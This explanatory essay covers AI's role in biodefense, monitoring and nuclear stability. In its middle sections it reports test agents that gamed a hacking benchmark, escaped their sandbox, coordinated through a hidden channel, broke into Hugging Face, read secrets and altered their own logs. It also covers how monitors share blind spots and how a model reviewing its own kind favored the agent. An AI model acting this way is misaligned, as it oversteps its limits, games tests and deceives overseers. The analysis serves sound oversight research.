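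But 100 days after the emergency declaration, there was still no approved vaccine against the virus. The first trial to test whether Oxford's vaccine prevents the disease began on November 30, about 200 days after the declaration. WHO expects results in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*.

Even instant design would have saved little of this time, because about four months passed between the first volunteer's dose and the start of the efficacy trial. Ervebo is a better comparison because it needed no design work. Regulators had already licensed this vaccine against the more common Zaire virus, and laboratory and animal studies suggested that it might also protect against Bundibugyo. Yet its efficacy trial in the DRC began only in October, more than four months into the emergency.

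The trial vaccinates "rings" of people who have been in contact with a confirmed patient. This is an efficient way to test a vaccine because these people are much more likely to be exposed than the general public. But health workers can't form a ring until they have traced the patient's contacts, which is difficult because the outbreak region is remote and armed violence there has affected health workers too.

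AI might shorten vaccine trials if it could identify a correlate of protection, an immune response that reliably predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected from the disease. Regulators could then judge a vaccine partly from blood tests, without waiting to see who falls ill. Oxford University and the Ellison Institute are using AI to look for such responses in data from deliberately infected volunteers. This could save months, but only if scientists know which response to measure before the outbreak. A newly engineered virus may also not behave like its relatives.

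Manufacturing and money are further limits. CEPI said in August that it needed $128 million in emergency funding to avoid delays to the late-stage trials. Spending on Ebola vaccine research had fallen by 25% in the 2024 financial year, according to the Secretariat, and manufacturers in poorer countries wait a long time for enzymes and other supplies. CEPI wants to secure factory capacity for 1 to 2 billion doses from 2027. Two billion doses would cover only about a quarter of the world's population, at one dose each.

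### Barriers that don't depend on the pathogen

A good mask filters out small airborne particles whatever virus they contain. Ventilation replaces the air in a room before much virus can build up, and filters remove particles from air that recirculates. Germicidal lamps use ultraviolet light to damage the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. The usual lamps can harm skin and eyes, so they have to shine where people aren't. A newer kind, far-UVC, uses a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living tissue.

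According to EA Crux Project, far-UVC can inactivate at least 95% of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms. That figure depends on the strength of the lamps and how air moves through the room. It also doesn't measure how many infections the lamps would prevent, since two people talking at close range may infect each other before the light has time to work.

As in Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042, these barriers can each let many infections through and still stop a virus together. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others on average. If better air in buildings prevents 40% of those infections and masks prevent 40% of the rest, each person infects 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

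People don't wear masks at home, and most homes won't have special lamps. If half of all infections happen in places without any of these barriers, each infected person still infects about 1.7 others, so the outbreak keeps growing, but much more slowly. If cases would otherwise double every 5 days, they now double about every 8.6 days. Over 100 days they multiply about 3,000-fold instead of a million-fold, which cuts the number of cases by a factor of more than 300 by the time the vaccine arrives.

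AI adds little to air filtration. It might help engineers decide where to put filters in an old building, but a filter works just as well without it. This is an advantage for a defender who worries about attackers with better AI, because a more capable model can't change whether a filter stops a given particle.

No barrier works against every pathogen, though. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so cleaner air would have done little to stop the outbreak in the DRC. Health workers there need gloves, gowns and safe ways to treat patients. Clean water and pest control matter more for some other diseases. Ventilation, masks and germicidal light protect against airborne pathogens, which include many that could spread fastest around the world.

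### How much AI helps a novice

The value of all these defenses depends partly on how many people could make a dangerous pathogen. AI models do very well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could guide a beginner through laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

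Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that modeled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

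Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These are too few successes to show whether AI helped or hurt. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this could still be chance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

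Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone's hands may teach laboratory technique better than reading instructions does. The models also often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

People who think the danger is exaggerated can fairly cite the trial as evidence that high test scores don't turn novices into virologists, but the trial doesn't show that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The success rates probably overstate what a novice could do alone, because participants were given a working laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to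 obtain, and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

The models are also old now. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate and point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Developers still assess their newer models partly with tests of knowledge, including in documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. Hong and colleagues think such tests may overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Without a similar trial of 2026 models, it is hard to say whether the gap between test scores and laboratory results has narrowed.

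The trial provides even less evidence about attackers who are already skilled. A small improvement for a few experts might matter more than a large one for many beginners, because a trained biologist can spot a model's errors and ask better questions. A government can also hire thousands of such people, as the Soviet Union did in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

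The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2025 RAND paper by Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*. Its subtitle, *Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries*, suggests that it compares the general situations of attackers and defenders rather than measuring how often attacks would succeed. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, RAND researchers Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve both detection and weapons. They treat its effect on the balance as an open question and propose a research agenda to study it.

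An earlier essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), describes several such asymmetries. One is the pathogen's head start. Another is that repairing a living body takes deeper knowledge than harming it, partly because a treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. The attacker can also choose from many possible pathogens, while the defender has to be ready for all of them. The essay concludes that defense will come later and be weaker even if both sides have excellent AI. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect cures to lag behind new threats.

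Advocates of defenses that work against any pathogen can accept most of this argument but reject its conclusion. The argument is strong against vaccines and drugs, which defenders have to design for a particular pathogen after it appears. It is much weaker against air filters, which are already running when an attack comes, don't have to treat anyone, and work without any information about the virus. According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which cites the RAND paper, society can steer innovation so that protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones. Any advantage attackers have now would then partly reflect what governments have chosen to fund. EA Crux Project is hopeful that defense may eventually win, but identifies the transition as a problem.

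That reply is persuasive for airborne diseases if the equipment is already in place. But the schools and hospitals that are slow to install software updates often also have old buildings and small budgets, and ventilation systems, unlike updates, have to be physically installed. If a city waits for an outbreak to order filters and lamps, and the work takes 90 days, infections that double every 5 days will have doubled 18 times before the equipment is running.

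## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Monitoring helps only if it produces a warning and someone acts on it in time, whereas an air filter works even if nobody knows there is a virus in the room. AI makes much more monitoring possible, because a model can read far more records than human staff could. People use AI monitoring, or propose to use it, for three different jobs.

| Job | What the monitor observes | What counts as an alarm | Who acts |
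|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people who misuse an AI service | Users' requests, the model's answers, and patterns across accounts | Signs of a crime, such as repeated attempts to break into computers | The developer, which can close accounts and warn victims or the police |
| Supervising AI agents at work | The agents' actions, their network traffic and often their written reasoning | An action outside the task, such as using someone else's password | The company that runs the agents, which can stop them |
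| Checking whether states keep an agreement | Satellite images, power use, chip sales and inspectors' records | A mismatch between what a government declared and what the evidence shows | Other governments, which can demand an inspection, protest or retaliate |

Governments have long guarded warheads against unauthorized use and counted each other's missile silos from space. But nuclear defense had no counterpart to supervising AI agents, because warheads don't act on their own.

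### Catching people who misuse AI

Suppose that 100 of the million conversations people have with a model in one day are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real. Developers can have a second model check the alarms before a person reads them. They can also look at what an account does over several weeks, since a single request is often ambiguous.

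Anthropic described a successful case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 its staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless individually, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Over about ten days the company closed the accounts, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. Its investigators also used Claude to analyze the evidence.

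The monitoring limited the damage but didn't prevent it, because the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets. Outsiders can't check much of the account, since Anthropic published few technical details. A developer can also monitor only the models it runs itself, so Anthropic couldn't have observed the group if it had used an open-weight model on its own computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

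In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and tries to use that flaw to break in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

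Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

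The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the same service. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems using flaws in its software and users' login credentials they had found exposed online. They ran their own commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code. The company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

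Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the aim was to pass a test, not to hurt Hugging Face. A monitor that looked only for hostility toward people might therefore have missed the agents, even though they took many actions outside the task that a monitor could have looked for.

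### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. Even so, the agents had about two and a half days between first taking data from a server and losing access on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT firm, attributes the delay to alerts that never got a high enough priority. Much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

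Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't know either, although its staff had been getting warnings for weeks.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools picked up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Agents kept using message boards |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scans to ExploitGym and decided that the test could continue |
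| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the software service | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaw, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The July 19 alert came eight days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face and six days after they lost access to it. The alert concerned a separate break-in, at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's staff connected the two break-ins the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

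OpenAI therefore had working alarms, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also shows. Deciding what the alarms meant was harder. In June, staff knew that agents were using a message board to move through the network, but the agents were taking a hacking test, where strange behavior is easy to excuse. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the message board's importance.

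Weak signals can be informative together. Suppose an agent breaks out in one run in 1,000, and a suspicious sign appears in 50% of those runs and 10% of ordinary ones. One sign raises the chance of a breakout to only about 0.5%, so staff would reasonably ignore it. Four such signs raise it to about 38% if they occur independently. The security training organization SANS notes that each of the early probes in the Hugging Face case fell below the threshold for escalation. It recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems because almost nobody has an honest reason to touch them, so a single alarm is strong evidence of an intrusion.

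### The monitoring OpenAI added

In response to the attack, OpenAI paused some training and expanded its monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Before the attack, it mostly monitored agents that help its own programmers. It now also monitors frontier models during training and testing, and aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools. Other additions include sensors on the machines that run the agents and tripwires like those SANS recommends.

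OpenAI also now expects its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July. On July 11, the agents took more than 11 hours after first stealing data to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. On July 19, they read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. Faster agents would leave people less time to decide what to do.

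OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents were very open in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues did find that some agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions, so monitors need records that agents can't change. The June alert also showed that paging the team does not stop anything by itself.

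False alarms may be the hardest problem to control. ExploitGym runs in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one agent in 1,000, a test with 50,000 agents would produce 50 false alarms. At half an hour each, they would take 25 hours to clear, and tired staff might start to dismiss alarms.

### When monitors share a blind spot

A company can add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, the two together miss only 1%. But if they miss exactly the same actions, they still miss 10%. Layered missile defenses are vulnerable to the same problem, which is called common-mode failure.

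Most pairs of monitors would fall somewhere in between. In the middle column below, half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, and the other half are independent.

| Number of monitors | Missed if independent | Missed if half of the misses are shared | Missed if all of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

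If the monitors share a blind spot, adding a third does almost nothing. The company would do better to pair the first monitor with a worse one of a different kind. If the second monitor missed 20% of dangerous actions, independently of the first, the share that both missed would fall to 2%. Staff would have to deal with more false alarms, since they have to respond when either monitor raises one. These average miss rates may also be too low for agents that try many methods and tell each other which ones work, because such agents will tend to settle on methods the monitors miss.

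AI models may share blind spots because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models from different companies. Using a monitor from a different company may therefore help less than one would hope.

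The investigation at OpenAI ran into this problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Its analyses often favored the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change as harmless. The first analysis didn't explicitly identify this as deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, it suggested that the first might have overstated the matter. The investigators never caught the model lying about the evidence, but they couldn't rule it out.

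Monitors that use different evidence can provide more useful diversity. A program that counts network connections doesn't read an agent's explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't mislead it. Similarly, a planted fake password can expose an agent that tries to use it, whatever explanation the agent gives. People also make different mistakes from models, though they can read only a small sample of the agents' activity. In July the most useful independent monitor was another company, which had its own records and its own reasons for concern.

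A monitor also has to be independent of the system it watches. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Two monitors with different designs can still fail together if an agent that takes over one server can switch off both.

### Checking whether states keep an agreement

Schneier thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. For more than a week after it began, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. A government in the same position could mistake an accident for an attack. Monitoring inside AI companies could help identify who was responsible sooner, but a rival government would have to believe what the companies found.

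Arms control has usually relied on evidence that each side collects for itself. The ABM Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union use their own satellites to check compliance, and forbade each to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. Although the satellites found it quickly, no one could make the Soviet Union respond. It insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

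AI can speed up the search. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid Broad Area Search and Detection of Chinese Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a neural network to search satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China. People who checked the locations it flagged took 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours for an unaided search, and were about as accurate.

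The same method could help find undeclared data centers under a treaty that limits AI training. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as roughly 80,000 American homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from above. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, five of which hide data centers, and an AI system catches 90% of the hidden ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. The system would produce about 105 alarms. Analysts could examine all of them closely, unlike the 10,000 daily alarms in the chatbot example, and could narrow the list with records of chip sales and electricity use. But falsely accusing a government would do much more political damage than a false alarm about a chatbot.

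Satellites can't show what the computers inside a building are doing, so inspectors would need the training records and monitoring devices that treaty advocates have proposed. A government may fear that inspectors will learn its secrets. AI might ease that fear, because a model could read confidential records inside a sealed facility, report only whether a training run had broken an agreed limit, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what was in the files. But neither government would trust a model that the other had built, and checking whether a model has been secretly designed to favor one side is itself an unsolved problem.

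The two governments could instead build and test a monitoring system together. That would make its findings harder to dismiss, but a government that wanted to cheat could test methods on its own copy until it found one the system missed. Each government would therefore have good reason to keep a second system secret, preferably one that worked differently.

### What it would cost to watch everyone

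Treaty inspectors monitor large buildings and AI developers monitor their own agents, so neither has to track ordinary people. Misuse detection is more intrusive because it involves reading users' conversations. Monitoring would have to go much further if a dangerous technology needed only a laptop or common laboratory supplies.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had found a way to make nuclear weapons from materials anyone could get. He argued that a few people in any large population want to cause mass destruction and that threats would not deter them all, so civilization could survive only by stopping almost every attempt in advance. One of his examples of how to do this is a "high-tech panopticon." Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings as they came in, and human officers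 would review anything suspicious. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom described the system to show what protection against some technologies might require, not to recommend building it. He warned that it could help a tyrant take or keep power. Even if a well-meaning government built it, a later one could use it to find every opponent. Buterin has this danger in mind when he insists on defenses that don't strengthen central authority.

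The low price also leaves out the cost of staff to check false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged each person once a year, it would raise about 22 million false alarms a day worldwide. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 460,000 officers working eight hours every day, and they would be looking into the private lives of people who had done nothing wrong.

How much monitoring a government could justify depends partly on how long dangerous AI needs large data centers. As long as it does, inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings. If Buterin is right that a laptop will eventually be enough, inspectors would then have to monitor people who own laptops.

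## Whether strong defenses would make rivals safer

A software patch or a vaccine usually protects some people without endangering others, but a defense against nuclear weapons can make a rival less safe by weakening its ability to retaliate. This worried McNamara even when missile defenses barely worked. In his 1984 article "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad," the American political scientist Charles Glaser asked whether better defenses would solve the problem.

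### Glaser's argument

Many critics of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative said it would fail. Glaser doubted it would make the United States safer even if it worked.

Suppose only the United States has a good defense. Soviet leaders can no longer count on retaliating, so they have to worry that the United States could attack or threaten them at little risk to itself. They will probably respond as McNamara predicted, by building more missiles or new kinds that get around the defense.

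The danger is greatest in a crisis, because a defense stops retaliation more easily than it stops a first strike. A country that attacks first can launch all its missiles together at a time it chooses. The victim has lost many missiles and perhaps its command posts, so it can send back only a weak, poorly coordinated attack, known as a ragged response.

For example, suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads. An American first strike destroys 90% of them, and the American defense intercepts 90% of the 100 fired in retaliation, so ten get through. If the Soviet Union had fired all 1,000 first, the same defense would have let 100 through. Ten warheads could still kill millions of people, and few leaders would accept that in peacetime. But a president who thinks war is about to start may see a first strike as a way to face ten warheads instead of 100. Soviet leaders can foresee this, which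 gives them a reason to launch before the Americans do.

Giving both countries a defense doesn't remove this temptation. In the table, each country has 1,000 warheads and a defense that protects only its cities, and whoever strikes first destroys 90% of the other's warheads.

| Share of warheads each defense stops | Warheads that hit a country if it strikes first | Warheads that hit it if its rival fires everything first |
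|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1 |

The pressure to strike first is probably strongest when defenses are somewhere between nonexistent and nearly perfect. Without defenses, a country that strikes first can still expect 100 warheads in return, so it gains nothing worthwhile. If defenses are nearly perfect, a country that waits can expect only one warhead to hit it, so it has little reason to strike first. Exactly where the pressure peaks depends on how much damage leaders would accept.

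In the 1986 panel discussion *Star Wars*, John Pike, a critic of the program, made this argument about leaky defenses on both sides. George Chapline, another panelist, said he knew of no rigorous argument that a leaky defense on one side would do similar harm. The example above shows how it could, but only if the first strike destroys most of the other side's weapons. If the strike destroyed only 10% of them, 90 warheads would still get through the defense, and striking first would hardly help.

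Glaser also thought that two countries with nearly perfect defenses would be in a fragile position. A few extra warheads make little difference when hundreds can already get through, but if none can, a country that secretly finds a way to get ten through can threaten its rival's cities without facing the same threat. Both governments would therefore keep looking for ways through the other's defense. They might also be more willing to fight a conventional war if they no longer feared a nuclear one.

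### Dyson's defended world

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued for defense in *Weapons and Hope*, also published in 1984. He disliked a peace that depended on threatening to kill millions of civilians. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Stepping Back From the Brink*, he favored a policy he called "Live and Let Live," in which a country keeps the ability to do as much damage as its rival but would rather protect itself than destroy that rival.

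Others had objected to the same threat. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints a proposal to limit only offensive weapons and encourage each side to defend itself as it likes. The proposal compares the populations of the two superpowers to the relatives ancient kings exchanged as hostages, and calls the arrangement neither moral nor prudent, a view Kosygin would probably have shared.

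Dyson did not think defenses could simply replace deterrence. In *Role of strategic space forces in a non-nuclear world* (Dyson, 1984), an excerpt from the book, he wrote that a missile is exposed to a space laser for only a few minutes, while the laser is always exposed and could be disabled by a pebble hitting it at orbital speed. He called a future of endless space weapons the "technical-follies future" because they would cost a lot and still not stop a large missile force.

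In the future he preferred, countries would first get rid of nearly all their nuclear weapons by agreement, then deploy small sensor satellites and non-nuclear interceptors to protect against cheaters. This order avoids much of Glaser's problem. If a country secretly kept ten warheads, a defense that stopped 90% of them would let only one through on average, so the country would gain much less from cheating. The defense also wouldn't weaken law-abiding countries' nuclear deterrents, because they would no longer have any.

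Dyson therefore agreed with his critics about the world of 1984. In a review of the book, *How should we rethink nuclear weapons policy?* (von Hippel, 1984), the physicist Frank von Hippel noted that Dyson accepted that defenses would be futile and counterproductive while countries could build as many missiles as they liked. The difficulty is getting to Dyson's defended world. Countries may refuse to disarm until they have defenses against cheating, but if they build the defenses first, their rivals may refuse to disarm.

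### Why the transition is dangerous

Several American analysts looked for a safe way to add defenses. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, found that the superpowers could do so without ever giving either one a strong reason to strike first, provided that the defenses could survive an attack. They found a safe transition less likely if both countries kept adding missiles that could destroy silos while leaving their own silos unprotected. Nitze had already made the survival of the defenses one of his tests.

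Four years later, Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, were more pessimistic. They found that nationwide defenses generally made a first strike more tempting if each superpower built them to compete with the other's missiles. A small defense against accidents and minor nuclear powers might be safe, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large to qualify. They also thought both countries would need effective bombers during any transition, presumably because missile defenses can't stop bombers.

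Protecting missile silos before cities would reduce the incentive to strike first. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* recommended that the United States start this way and plan a longer transition afterwards. In the earlier example, a silo defense that cut the losses from a first strike from 90% to 45% would leave 550 warheads. Even if a city defense stopped 90% of those, 55 would get through instead of ten, so the attacker would have much less to gain.

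*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a more general reason to worry about the transition. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any war is long and destructive. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. That last point hardly applies to nuclear war, but a world moving from strong offense to strong defense may still have to pass through a moderate offensive advantage, the worst case in the model.

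### AI against submarines and mobile missiles

AI could revive Glaser's problem even without better interceptors. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways a country might use AI to escape retaliation. It could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems that carry launch orders, or greatly improve its missile defenses. They think all three would remain very hard.

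Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works in seawater, so navies listen for them, but the ocean is noisy and submarines are quiet by design. Nuclear submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones to search promising areas. The country that owns the submarines could respond by jamming the sensors or using decoys that play recorded submarine noise.

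An attacker also has to find every submarine. Suppose a country has ten at sea and AI gives its rival a 90% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%. With a 99% chance for each, it rises to about 90%. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so if one escaped, a missile defense that stopped 90% of its warheads could still let 20 through. But the outcomes may not be independent, because a method that finds one quiet submarine might find the others too.

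Road-mobile missiles look more vulnerable. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, so developers have pictures to train AI on. But the missiles' owners can use cheap countermeasures, such as nets over roads, decoy trucks and faster launchers. On open ground, a launcher that drives for an hour at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometers, and doubling its speed would quadruple that area.

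AI can also help a country hide its weapons. The Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and that AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed. A rival that can't tell real weapons from false ones would hesitate to attack. But uncertainty about the nuclear balance might lead both countries to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

### AI against interceptors' targets and command systems

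Better software could help a missile defense tell warheads from decoys, but the defender would still have to build the interceptors. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a perfect defense is even less plausible than a perfect first strike. An attacker could use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly because it fears American missile defenses. A country could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance. A speaker in the 1986 *Star Wars* discussion imagined a terrorist flying a hydrogen bomb across the Mexican border in a bale of marijuana.

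Attacks on command systems may be the most plausible use of AI, because leaders in a deep bunker still need a way to send orders. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that hackers can't reach the weapons directly, because the weapons are not networked, but might reach the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon thinks governments could respond by disconnecting more of these systems from other networks and by using codes printed on paper. He also thinks a cyberattack would probably disable a nuclear force only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

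The skeptics' best argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming attack. It would take thousands of steps against a rival doing everything possible to prevent it. An AI might estimate a 99% chance of success, but a president would have no good way to check the estimate. Winter-Levy notes that American leaders didn't attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

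A government that believes its weapons have become vulnerable may do something dangerous even if it is wrong. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Winter-Levy expects that if AI improves faster than countries can protect their weapons, a first strike will sometimes look more promising. New sensors in the ocean would give a rival some warning, but a country that used AI to reanalyze old satellite data might give none, so the rival couldn't know whether its own launchers were still hidden.

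Leaders who fear such a breakthrough could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically if an attack cuts off the leadership. Goldstein and Salib warn that both would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. AI could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war even if it never becomes able to find submarines. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still has a partly automatic launch system from the Soviet era, and North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

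### Golden Dome

The United States is developing a new national missile defense, Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. That May, he put its cost at about $175 billion and said it would be working before his term ends in January 2029. The plan includes interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the same month that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. At those prices, $175 billion is likely to fall far short of paying for the program's stated goals.

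Trump's order covers attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones, which makes it more ambitious than the limited defenses that McNamara and Bush described. China and Russia jointly called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in May 2025. They have reason to respond even if they doubt it will work, since a small system could grow. *Strategic Defenses*, an analysis that followed the Missile Defense Act of 1991, similarly argued that a limited defense may stop or reverse cuts in nuclear weapons even if it only appears able to cancel a rival's deterrent. Defenses that protect troops from nearby missile attacks need not have this effect.

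In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) looked for a defense that would worry Russia and China less. They preferred interceptors based on land or at sea that hit a missile while its engines were still burning. Such interceptors have to be close to the launch site, so they might reach North Korean missiles but not those deep inside Russia. Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors, by contrast, would pass over Russia and China too. Glaser and Fetter also suggested agreements to limit both offense and defense, and cuts to the American weapons that could destroy Russian missiles.

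China was harder to reassure because it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, each with one warhead. Glaser and Fetter expected it to respond to an American defense by building more. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 warheads of all kinds by mid-2024. This fits their prediction, but China may have had other reasons to expand its arsenal, including better American conventional weapons and its own growing ambitions.

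### Does the same logic apply to software and disease?

Glaser's argument doesn't apply to most of the AI defenses people propose, because no rival's security depends on American hospitals having bad software or unfiltered air.

Some governments may rely on access to their rivals' computers, though. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had hidden in the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water systems. Chinese leaders may hope that the threat of blackouts would keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. If AI helped American companies find and remove the intruders, that threat would weaken. China might then look for new ways in, or in a crisis it might use the access it still had for fear of losing it.

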